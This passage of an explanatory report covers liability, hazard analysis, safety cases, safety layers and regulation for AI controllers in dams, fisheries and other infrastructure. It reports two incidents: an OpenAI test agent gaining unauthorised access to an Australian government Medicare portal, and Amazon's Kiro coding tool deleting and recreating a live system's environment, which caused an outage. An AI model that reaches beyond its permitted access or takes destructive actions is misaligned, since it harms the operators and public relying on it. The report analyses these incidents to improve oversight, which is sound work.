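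The defence is more convincing when a controller keeps learning while in use and causes a kind of harm nobody had considered. It might learn to time its water releases to electricity prices and wash away the eggs of a fish that no survey had found there. But a human operator who followed the same prices would have much the same excuse, so the uncertainty comes as much from the ecosystem as from the controller's learning.

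Foreseeability can also return under strict liability, through the development-risk defence. In the EU, this defence depends on what the most advanced available knowledge could have revealed, not on what the developer actually knew, so it would fail for a developer who skipped a well-known test. But the more opaque the controller, the more expensive it is for either side to prove what testing could have found.

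### When the victim is a wetland

The residents can claim for their houses and know the date the water came in, but the damage to the wetland may take years to show. Suppose 400 pairs of birds nested there before the flood and only 250 do four years later, after a drought. At a similar wetland nearby, which had the same drought but no flood, the number fell from 400 pairs to 300. The comparison suggests that the flood accounts for about 50 of the 150 lost pairs. Without the second wetland, nobody could separate the flood's effect from the drought's, however detailed the controller's logs were.

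The time limit for a claim can also run out before the harm appears. The simulated fishery collapsed 12 years after the first wrong quota. A ten-year limit that started when the quota software entered service would have expired two years before the collapse, so a claim would have been too late even if the directive covered that kind of loss.

Often there is also no one able or willing to sue on nature's behalf. Wild fish and birds generally belong to no one, and a landowner may not mind losing a marsh. Some countries have changed this by giving ecosystems legal rights. In 2022, Spain granted legal personality to the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon, and anyone can go to court to defend it.

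The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 makes the operator of a damaging activity pay to prevent or repair harm to protected species and habitats, water and land. A public authority enforces this duty, and affected people and environmental groups can ask it to act. The authority doesn't have to prove fault for a list of riskier activities, which includes holding back water under a permit. The reservoir's operator would therefore be the obvious party to answer for harm to the wetland, whether a person, a program or an AI controlled the gates.

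The operator could still blame the storm, since the directive exempts damage from a natural phenomenon of "exceptional, inevitable and irresistible character". The authority could reply that a setting of 90 million would have prevented the overflow, so the damage wasn't inevitable. Member states may also excuse an operator from the cost if it was not at fault and either complied with its permit or could not have known of the danger given the science of the time.

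A permit does not automatically excuse harm, though. A man with fishing rights downstream of a hydropower plant in Austria complained that the plant killed fish by changing the water level. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his case that national law could not exclude all damage covered by a permit, and that holders of fishing rights had to be able to seek a review.

So the fifth premise is weak for the flooded town, where there are several possible defendants under the law and the dispute is mainly about evidence. It is stronger for slow ecological harm, especially outside the protected habitats that the directive covers, because of delay, mixed causes and the lack of a claimant. All three problems would remain if an engineer using a spreadsheet had made the decision.

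### Robodebt, Medicare and Amazon

Australia's Robodebt scheme, often cited as a warning about AI, used simple automation. From 2016 to 2019 the government used it to identify people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It took each recipient's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and nothing while on benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. The government could then demand money back even if they had truthfully reported no income while on benefits.

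The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, many of whom had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that officials had received advice in 2014 that the method of calculating debts was inconsistent with the law. Matthias's argument doesn't apply here because the rule was easy to read and its errors were predictable. Robodebt was a problem of many hands, made worse by people who ignored or withheld what they knew. The calculation was simple, yet it continued through three years of public complaints, so opacity is not the main obstacle to accountability. An opaque system could still have made the Royal Commission's work much harder.

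A more recent Australian case involved a delay before anyone could be held to account. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. The portal holds aggregate figures and doesn't control any equipment. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

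| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency, Services Australia, keeps for public tip-offs |
| 11 September | Agency staff first look at the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that 84 days passed between the access and OpenAI's email notification. About two-thirds of that time passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident. OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government was also slow, as the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

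The agency also depended on OpenAI for the facts. In its first email, the company reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but it later included credentials among the material accessed, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI had to explain itself while a government taskforce was still considering whether anyone had committed an offence.

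The fault behind a flood might go unnoticed for 84 days, even though the flood itself would not. If the reservoir controller's developer finds in its logs that one version of the model mishandles long storms, the other dam operators using that version will keep running it until the developer tells them.

Amazon and its critics agree on many of the events in their dispute but not on what to call the cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a system. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. It affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one region. Amazon blames user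 error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action.

Both explanations could be true. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and according to the report the AI tool had the same permissions as its operator and needed no second person's approval. When a tool takes a destructive action that a company's controls allow, both the tool and the company contribute to the outage. "User error" also blames the engineer, although Amazon designed the approval process and later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That change suggests that the outage involved more than the engineer's mistake.

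The dispute came up again over separate outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. Amazon wrote an internal review of the December outage, but customers can't use it to check either account.

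## Testing and limiting a single AI controller

A company that runs a dam may have to defend its AI controller to a regulator before using it, or to a court after a flood. It needs assurance, which is evidence and argument that justify confidence in the controller's safety. Engineers provide assurance partly by looking for ways the controller could cause harm and testing for them. No search finds every hazard, so they also limit what the controller can do.

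### Finding the hazards

Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Older methods estimate how likely each part is to fail and combine the estimates, so they can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected a landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but it was not in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

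*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a control loop can cause a loss even when every component in it works properly. The flood at the hypothetical reservoir was this kind of accident, because the gates opened at 95 million cubic metres, as the engineers had intended.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such accidents as well as ordinary breakdowns. It has four steps.

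1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as flooded houses or a city without water. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Too little room in the reservoir for the coming storm is a hazard. The storm itself isn't, because the designers can't control it, and neither is a jammed gate, which is only a possible cause. Each hazard gives a constraint: the reservoir must always have enough room.
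2. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The regulator oversees the dam company, its operators supervise the AI, and the AI moves the gates. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The drawing alone can expose a flaw, such as a controller that lacks information it needs. The Folsom Reservoir controller, which observes only storage and the month, would have no arrow bringing it a forecast.
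3. **Unsafe commands.** They take each command and work out when it could cause a hazard.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out why each unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might have no effect.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be unsafe. For the command that opens the gates, they might look like this:

| Type | Example at the reservoir |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The gates stay shut while a storm fills a nearly full reservoir |
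| The controller gives it | The gates open when the river below is already in flood |
| It comes too early or too late | The gates open when there is no longer room for the rest of the storm |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The gates close during a pause in the rain |

The analysts have to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard would probably stop it, because the safeguard might fail too.

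*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) traces many loss scenarios to a flawed process model, the controller's internal picture of what it controls. At the reservoir, a low forecast or a stuck water gauge would make that model wrong. In the other group of scenarios, the command is right but nothing happens, for example because a gate is jammed. The analysts turn each scenario into a requirement, for instance that the controller check its forecast against the rain that has already fallen. If they add a safeguard, they include it in the diagram and repeat the analysis, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes for systems with machine-learned parts.

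Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same scenarios and many more, and cost less. They are promoting their own method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. The results of the last step may also depend on the analyst. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version that he says is more repeatable and often catches unknown flaws, but takes longer to teach. Neither version estimates how often an unsafe command will occur.

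Learned controllers make the last step harder, because engineers can't read a neural network to find out why it would keep the gates shut. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore replace much of the reading with experiments. They trained a controller to fly a delivery drone through a forest, then split the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Their method tests each phase separately under worsening disturbances, such as noisy sensors, delayed responses and winds of up to 40 miles per hour. Engineers use the failures to change the reward or the training conditions, then test again.

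A dam company could do the same with dry seasons, the days before a storm and the storm itself, using forecasts that are increasingly wrong. The tests would reveal failures only in the conditions engineers thought to try, and Senczyszyn and colleagues say that their method cannot give formal guarantees. The engineers would also have to repeat earlier tests after each retraining.

### The safety case

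A hazard analysis produces a long list of dangers and requirements. A safety case turns that list into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, which killed 167 people.

The main claim for the reservoir might be that the AI will not make it overflow in any storm the dam is designed to handle. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the company would divide it into smaller ones:

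| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the important hazards | STPA records, outside review | The analysts missed a scenario |
| The AI rarely gives an unsafe command | Simulated storms, operating history | The simulator is inaccurate, or the history contains few storms |
| A separate safety layer stops unsafe commands | Calculations, gate tests | The layer and the AI share a faulty gauge |
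| Staff can return to the old controller in time | Timed drills | The drills were easier than a real storm |

The argument connects these claims to the main one. In this case, the argument is that an overflow requires both an unsafe command from the AI and a failure of the protections around it. A reviewer who disagrees can point to the claim or connection that seems weak. The stated use matters too, because evidence for one reservoir may not apply to another with smaller gates.

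The company writing a safety case usually wants it to succeed, so the safety case can be a poor way to find problems. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A reviewer whose job is to find faults, and who can delay the project, would help guard against this.

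### Safety levels and standards for AI

A safety case also needs a limit on how often dangerous failures may occur. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, which put or keep equipment in a safe state, for example by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. For a function that works continuously, the weakest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each further level is ten times stricter.

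Hardware wears out more or less at random, so engineers can estimate how often it will fail, but a software error is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. As well as failure rates, the standard therefore sets out how to specify, write, review and test software, with more demanding methods at higher levels. Many of those methods assume that engineers can compare readable code with a written specification.

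In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), a technical report that gives information but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A 2023 draft with the same title lists obstacles to testing AI, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and drift. Its listed remedies include a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits.

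The successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. Experts in AI and functional safety are writing it together, according to BSI, the British standards body. Work has been slow. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project that began in February 2025. Part 3, which contains examples, was at the committee-draft stage at ISO/IEC when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

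IEC 61508 is also changing. The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the next one as expected in early 2027. IEC records that voting on the new Part 2 closed on 13 November 2026. Draft text from BSI sorts AI into classes. Roughly, existing safety methods can handle class I, while class II needs additional methods. Under the draft, the standard will cover class II only in combination with TS 22440.

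A company that wants to put a neural network inside a safety function therefore has no finished international requirements to follow. A conventional safety function that guards an AI is much easier to justify because engineers can design and test the guard under the existing standard. This is probably the strongest practical reason to keep AI out of safety functions for now.

### What four years without a failure can show

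Companies often offer a controller's record as evidence that it is safe. Suppose it fails dangerously at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, and one failure does not affect the chance of another. The chance of no failures in *T* hours is

*e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>

As the assumed rate rises, this chance falls. It reaches 5% when *λT* is the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. A clean record of *T* hours therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about

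3 / *T*

The AI at Yokkaichi has reportedly run for four years without model-related problems. If we count this as 35,040 hours without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is 3/35,040, or about 9 in 100,000 per hour. That is about one every 16 months. The true rate could be far lower, but we can't tell from this record alone.

Showing that a controller meets even the weakest level in IEC 61508 takes much longer:

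| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

A single failure along the way would raise the 34 years to about 54.

These figures depend on assumptions that favour the controller. The failure rate has to stay constant, although equipment ages and sensors drift. The controller also has to stay the same, so a company that retrains it every day can't simply add the days together. Staff have to notice every dangerous failure, including those that an interlock corrects before they cause harm.

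A record of safe operation predicts future safety only if future conditions resemble past ones. If a dangerous storm comes on average once in 25 years, there is about an 85% chance that four years of operation include none. For a reservoir, counting storms is therefore more informative than counting hours of operation. A controller that has handled 12 serious storms without a failure could still have up to a 22% chance of failing in the next one, at 95% confidence.

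Running 34 identical controllers for a year would produce 34 years of experience, but if they all had the same mild year, none would have faced a severe storm. Simulation can supply thousands of storms, though its results are only as reliable as the simulator. IEC says the third edition of IEC 61508 will include revised wording and examples on when equipment counts as "proven in use".

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made much the same argument about conventional software in 1993. Engineers have always needed reasons beyond a system's operating record to trust it in rare events, such as a simple design and code that several people have reviewed. A learned controller offers fewer of those reasons, so more of the evidence for its reliability has to come from its operating record.

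A separate protection system can make accidents much rarer by blocking the AI's dangerous commands. Suppose the AI gives 9 such commands per 100,000 hours, the highest rate consistent with four years without a dangerous command, and the protection system fails to stop one in 100 of them. Accidents would then occur about once in 127 years. Engineers can check the one-in-100 figure fairly quickly, because about 300 tests without a failure are enough. But the tests must be realistic, and the protection system must not fail for the same reason as the AI.

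### An independent safety layer

The simplest protection is a fixed threshold, such as a rule that opens the gates once storage reaches a certain level. A more flexible safety layer allows the AI's action only if a simple fallback controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known design of this kind, Simplex, in 2001.

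The calculation is easy for a small hypothetical reservoir that holds 100 units of water. The worst storm brings 12 units an hour for four hours. The fallback opens the gates fully, which releases 8 units an hour. At the start of each hour, the layer checks how much the AI plans to release.

Suppose storage is *S* when the storm begins and the AI plans to release *u* in the first hour. Storage after that hour will be *S* + 12 − *u*. If the fallback then takes over, storage will rise by 4 an hour for three hours, or 12 in total. To avoid an overflow,

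*S* + 12 − *u* + 12 ≤ 100

which means that *u* must be at least *S* − 76. The AI may therefore withhold all water in the first hour only if storage is at most 76. At 80 it must release at least 4. At 84 it must release 8, the maximum, and above 84 no release is enough.

The layer repeats the check each hour, with less of the storm left to come. Here the reservoir starts at 76, and the AI trusts a bad forecast and tries to withhold all water throughout:

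| Hour | Storage at start | AI's planned release | Least safe release | Storage at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| 2 | 88 | 0 | 8 | 92 |
| 3 | 92 | 0 | 8 | 96 |
| 4 | 96 | 0 | 8 | 100 |

The layer allows the AI's commands for one hour, then overrides them for the rest of the storm, and the reservoir ends exactly full. A fixed threshold of 90 would have opened the gates ten minutes later and let about 1.3 units overflow.

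A reviewer can check the calculation by hand without understanding the neural network, and the same check works for any AI, including one that behaves unexpectedly. The guarantee depends on the numbers assumed for the reservoir. If inflow reaches 14 an hour, a reservoir that starts at 84 with its gates fully open ends at 108, so 8 units overflow. A jammed gate that cuts the maximum release from 8 to 6 has the same effect, and a storm that lasts a fifth hour adds 4 units.

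Designers can assume a worse storm, but with an inflow of 14, the highest safe starting level falls from 84 to 76. The layer also has to act before the storm, because no safe option is left if the reservoir is already too full when the rain starts. Unless there is enough warning to lower the water first, the reservoir has to stay at or below the safe starting level whenever such a storm is possible, so the city loses that storage even in years when no storm comes.

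The layer needs its own gauge, logic and connection to the gates. Suppose it and the AI share a gauge that reads 3 units too low. When real storage is 79, the gauge reads 76, so the layer lets the AI withhold all water for an hour. The reservoir then overflows by 3 units, even though the layer calculated everything correctly.

Senczyszyn and colleagues note that such shields are effective against known hazards but less effective against behaviour that designers did not anticipate. The reservoir's layer stops any behaviour that would cause an overflow, but it would not stop the AI from draining the reservoir before a dry summer. Preventing that would require a second constraint, on minimum storage, and the designers would have to decide which constraint takes priority if the two conflict.

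The layer also records each unsafe command it overrules before any harm is done. These overrides happen much more often than floods, so the company could treat an increase in them as a warning that the AI is getting worse.

### The nine agencies' guidance

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its eight partner agencies advise companies to consider whether established technology would meet their needs before they turn to a newer and more complex AI system. For companies that go ahead, the advice most relevant to a single controller is as follows:

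- **Failsafes.** Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety procedures.
- **Fallback thresholds.** Operators should decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before a non-AI system takes over.
- **Logging.** Operators should record the AI's inputs and outputs, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.
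- **Limits on control.** Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them.
- **Staged testing.** The AI should start on test equipment, move to realistic systems that are not in production, and only then run in the plant.

A fallback threshold could have prevented the flood at the hypothetical reservoir, where inflow far exceeded the forecast on the first day. If the company had set the AI to hand over to the old controller whenever inflow reached twice the forecast, the old controller would have had just enough time to release the excess. People who rarely run a process may be slow to take it over, so an automatic fallback is usually safer than a manual one when time is short. Thapa and colleagues propose judging infrastructure AI partly by the time between detecting a failure and containing it.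 A company could measure that time in a drill.

The strictest advice is about large language models. CISA and its partners say that these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. This would rule out using a language model as the reservoir's safety layer but not using one to summarise maintenance records, even though a wrong summary could still lead a person to make a bad safety decision.

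The guidance also recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately, and that let the operator switch AI features off. Such a contract would help the other dam operators in the earlier example, who keep using a faulty version of a controller until its developer tells them about the fault.

The guidance gives no figures for thresholds or for how much testing is enough. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a document that covers everything from dams to traffic signals, but two companies with very different levels of protection could both claim to follow it. The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though a court in a negligence case might still treat it as evidence of what a reasonable operator would have done.

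### Testing a harvest rule on many fisheries

Fisheries scientists test fishing quotas in simulations because they have no equipment separate from the sea to test them on. This method is called management strategy evaluation. Scientists at the International Whaling Commission helped develop it in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2011 the commission that manages southern bluefin tuna adopted a catch rule tested this way.

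The method tests a complete rule for setting catches, including the surveys it depends on. First, managers and the people affected agree on what they want, such as a low risk of collapse and steady catches. Scientists then build many simulated stocks that differ in ways the real stock might, such as how fast the fish grow. A simulated survey gives an imperfect count of each stock, the rule sets a catch from that count, and the simulation advances one year. After several simulated decades, scientists compare how each candidate rule performed across all the stocks.

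A small version can use the formula from the collapsing fishery, with a starting stock of 500 tonnes and three possible growth rates. The table compares a fixed quota of 125 tonnes with a rule that takes 20% of the surveyed stock each year. In the last column, the surveys overestimate the stock by 25%, so the rule takes 25% of the actual stock.

| Growth rate | Fixed quota of 125 tonnes | 20% rule, accurate surveys | 20% rule, surveys 25% too high |
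|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stock stays at 500 | Stock settles at 600, catch at 120 | Stock settles at 500, catch at 125 |
| 0.4 | Collapse in year 12 | Stock settles at 500, catch at 100 | Stock settles at 375, catch at 94 |
| 0.3 | Collapse in year 8 | Stock settles at 333, catch at 67 | Stock settles at 167, catch at 42 |

The fixed quota looks fine when tested only at the growth rate its designers expected. The 20% rule never causes a collapse here, even with bad surveys, but the last result is poor enough that managers might prefer a lower percentage.

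Scientists could test an AI in the same way, by giving it the simulated counts and applying the quotas it sets. They would not need to know how it works. They should keep some simulated stocks out of its training, because an AI can learn to do well only on the stocks it was trained on. The main weakness is that all the simulations might share a mistake. Every stock in the table lives in a sea that can support 1,000 tonnes, so scientists could not tell from this test how a rule would perform if warming water halved that figure.

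### Small trials and weaker safety layers

A small trial in the real ecosystem can reveal mistakes that every simulation shares. An agency might let an AI set the catch in one bay for a few years and compare the bay with a similar one under the old rule. The agency should decide beforehand what result would end the trial, and choose changes it can undo. Lowering a catch is usually easy to reverse, but raising it may not be if the stock falls too far to recover.

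Keeping a trial small can make it harder to learn from. A survey could miss a small change, like the first year's decline in the collapsing fishery, but a change large enough to detect quickly may be too large to undo. Fish also swim between bays, so the untouched bay may lose fish to the trial bay or replenish its stock.

An independent safety layer would ideally limit the damage while managers learn, but it is harder to build for a fishery than for a reservoir. Suppose a layer has to keep a stock above 200 tonnes. A survey counts 300 tonnes but may be 25% too high, so the real stock could be as low as 240. If no young fish survive that year, the layer can allow a catch of at most 40 tonnes. If disease could also kill a fifth of the stock, only 192 tonnes might remain without any fishing, so no quota would be safe.

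The reservoir can also reach a point where no action is safe, but its engineers know where that point is. They can measure the water level, estimate the worst storm from long records, and rely on open gates to release water. A fishery agency has only an uncertain count of the fish, may never have seen the worst disease or heatwave, and can't make the fish recover by closing the fishery. People also have to agree on the limit, which depends on how much risk they will accept for the stock and for the fishers who make their living from it.

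Many agencies already have something similar, a rule that cuts or stops fishing when the estimated stock falls below a set limit. An AI could work within such a rule, but the agency would need a wide margin to allow for poor surveys, and that would mean closing the fishery in some years when the stock is healthy.

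## Assurance and regulation for whole systems

A safety case covers one controller in one place and rests on assumptions about its surroundings. When many controllers run at once, each is part of the others' surroundings, so the assumptions behind their safety cases may not all hold at the same time, even if each case is sound on its own.

### Safe apart, unsafe together

Suppose three reservoirs stand on three tributaries of one river. In a severe storm, a safety layer at each dam opens the gates to release 5 million cubic metres a day, the most that the tributary below can carry. The tributaries meet above a town, where the river can carry 12 million a day. If a storm over the whole region triggers all three layers, 15 million a day reaches the town and floods it, even though each layer has worked as its engineers proved it would.

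The engineers could cap each release at 4 million. If the storm brings each reservoir 10 million a day for three days, storage would rise by 18 million instead of 15 million, so each company would have to keep another 3 million of space empty. No company would discover this by studying only its own dam, and each would prefer the other two to give up the storage.

Backup resources can run out in the same way. A hundred water companies might each show that an engineer from their shared supplier can reach their site within two hours. But if the supplier has ten engineers, it can't do this for all hundred companies when a faulty update affects them at once. As in the earlier calculation for a shared model, a good average record can hide this risk for a long time.

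Nobody can test every combination of controllers, since a hundred of them form 4,950 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Other industries faced this problem before AI, and their remedies give some idea of what works.

### Registers and different suppliers

A register records which organisations use which models, versions and suppliers. When one operator finds a fault, a regulator can use the register to warn every other operator with the same fault.

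Aviation shows how quickly a fault can be corrected across a fleet. In November 2025 Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer on its A320 family. Because manufacturers, airlines and authorities track the software on each aircraft, they could identify about 6,000 that might need attention. Airlines fixed nearly all of them within days, mostly by restoring an earlier software version.

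Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors used these registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical to the sector, which puts them under direct oversight. The registers have shown where firms depend on the same supplier, but it is too early to say whether they have prevented any outages.

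The main burden is keeping a register up to date. A central list of who runs which systems would also be useful to an attacker. The list is harder to compile for AI because a supplier's product may rely on another company's model, data and cloud service. Thapa and colleagues describe the tools for making such inventories as immature, and add that knowing where a component came from doesn't show that it behaves safely.

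Supplier diversity is meant to prevent shared faults. The A320's flight controls use two types of computer with different processors and separately written software. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has for decades asked plants with digital protection systems to show that they could cope if one software fault disabled every copy of the system. A plant might install a second system of a different design, or show that operators could act by hand in time. Since 2023 the commission has also accepted risk calculations as part of a plant's case for not installing a second system.

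Diversity is expensive because somebody has to build, test and maintain everything twice, and it provides less independence than one might expect. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same program separately. Most versions were very reliable, but in a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent. AI models from different companies can also fail on the same inputs, as the weather models did on record heat. A simple rule-based system is probably a better backup for a neural network than a second neural network.

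### Stress tests and drills

In a joint stress test, a supervisor tests a group of organisations against the same bad scenario. In 2009 US regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, which helped to restore confidence in the banks. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011, partly because the scenario did not include a government defaulting on its debt, but needed a rescue that October.

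Those tests mostly examined banks one at a time. The Bank of England came closer to testing a whole system in an exercise that ended in 2024. About 50 firms described how they would respond to a market shock, and the Bank then showed them the combined effect of their responses. It found that some investment firms were counting on funding that banks did not expect to provide, much as the hundred water companies were counting on help that the ten engineers could not give them all.

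A test for infrastructure could connect copies of the real controllers to a simulated river or grid, then run scenarios such as a regional storm or a faulty update. Grid planners already simulate the loss of lines and power stations, so some of the simulation tools exist. But Thapa and colleagues find that research testbeds usually model one bounded system. They want tests that also include old equipment, supplier-controlled components and the procedures that operators follow. Suppliers would have to provide working copies of their controllers, and the results would go out of date whenever someone retrained a controller.

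Drills test whether people can still run a system by hand. Airline pilots regularly practise handling failures in simulators. On the North American grid, NERC's standards require that each generator meant to restart a dead network without outside power be tested at least every three years. Control-room staff must also train each year on restoring the system.

The best evidence for the value of manual skills comes from Ukraine. In December 2015 attackers remotely opened circuit breakers and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, although the control systems took much longer to repair. The case doesn't show how much drills help, because those staff were already used to manual switching. Staff at a utility that had relied on AI for ten years might do worse.

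Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on whether people can observe an AI system and take control from it. A drill would test both. Drills take staff time and can cause outages, so companies tend to hold them one site at a time on quiet days. A regulator would need to drill several companies together to find out whether they all relied on the same repair crews.

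### Reporting and investigation

Nuclear power shows clearly what happens without good incident reporting. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. Nobody had given its operators a clear warning, and part of the core melted. The industry then set up an organisation to share lessons between plants.

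Since 1976, NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, has collected confidential safety reports from US pilots and controllers. It receives about 100,000 a year. People who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to be honest. NASA has to pay analysts to read the reports, and voluntary reports can't measure how often something happens. Air travel has become much safer since 1976, but for so many reasons that nobody can say how much reporting contributed.

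Infrastructure operators could report when their safety layers override AI commands. One override a month at one reservoir might mean little. If 40 operators of the same model all saw an increase in the same week, the supplier would have good reason to look for a shared fault.

After a serious accident, independent investigators work out what happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the aviation regulator and so can criticise it. The board also doesn't decide who is liable, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. It costs about $140 million a year.

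A regulator that suspects a fault in a shared AI controller needs the power to suspend it everywhere before the final investigation report is ready, because the fault could cause another accident in the meantime. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, one crashed off Indonesia after automatic software, reacting to one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed its nose down. Investigators and Boeing had a good idea of the software's role within weeks, but other aircraft with the same software kept flying until a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people.

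### Authority that can be taken back

In a review published in August 2026, Thapa and colleagues examined how general-purpose AI, such as language models and agents, changes the security of infrastructure. They screened 250 records from January 2015 to January 2026, kept 226, and examined these with fifty questions, ten on each of five topics. Of these sources, 157 dealt with what AI lets attackers and defenders do. Only 23 dealt with how failures spread between systems, and the researchers describe the evidence on this as sparse.

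They conclude that, by default, an AI's authority over high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions should be limited, observable and reversible, and people should be able to take over. At a reservoir, for example, the AI could be allowed to move the gates only within a set range, while staff could see and log every command and immediately restore the previous version of the software.

Reversibility is the hardest of these to achieve because cancelling a command may not undo its effects. An operator can close a gate but can't bring back the water that went through it, and a fishery agency can lower a quota but can't return last year's catch. Where the effects are permanent, the AI would need approval beforehand, which brings back the problem of people who approve everything.

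The recommendation seems sensible, but the review didn't test it. It synthesises published work and doesn't compare accident rates with and without such limits. Its search also excluded safety failures unrelated to security, so it provides less evidence about a learned controller on a valve. Nor does limiting each controller prevent harmful interactions between them, since the three safety layers that together flooded the town were all limited, observable and easy to switch off.

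### AI that nobody approved

All of these practices assume that operators know what AI they have. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, June 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they do. It reports interviews with 32 executives, managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval.

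Twenty-six of the 27 organisations reported that people were using unapproved AI tools. The other had blocked such tools early. One interviewee guessed that 80 or 90% of people used them, mostly to draft documents, look up regulations or write code. Some had uploaded engineering drawings to public chatbots. At one organisation, software that watches for data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

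No interviewee in the study reported unapproved AI agents or any use of AI in safety-critical control, and the incidents it describes did little visible harm. But senior staff may not know everything that happens on site, especially on personal phones. Interviewees also said administrators with wide permissions could install tools themselves.

Approved software raises the same problem. Suppliers add AI features in routine updates, and one interviewee complained that they change the underlying model "whenever they want". A maintenance program that a company registered truthfully in January could contain an unassessed AI model by March.

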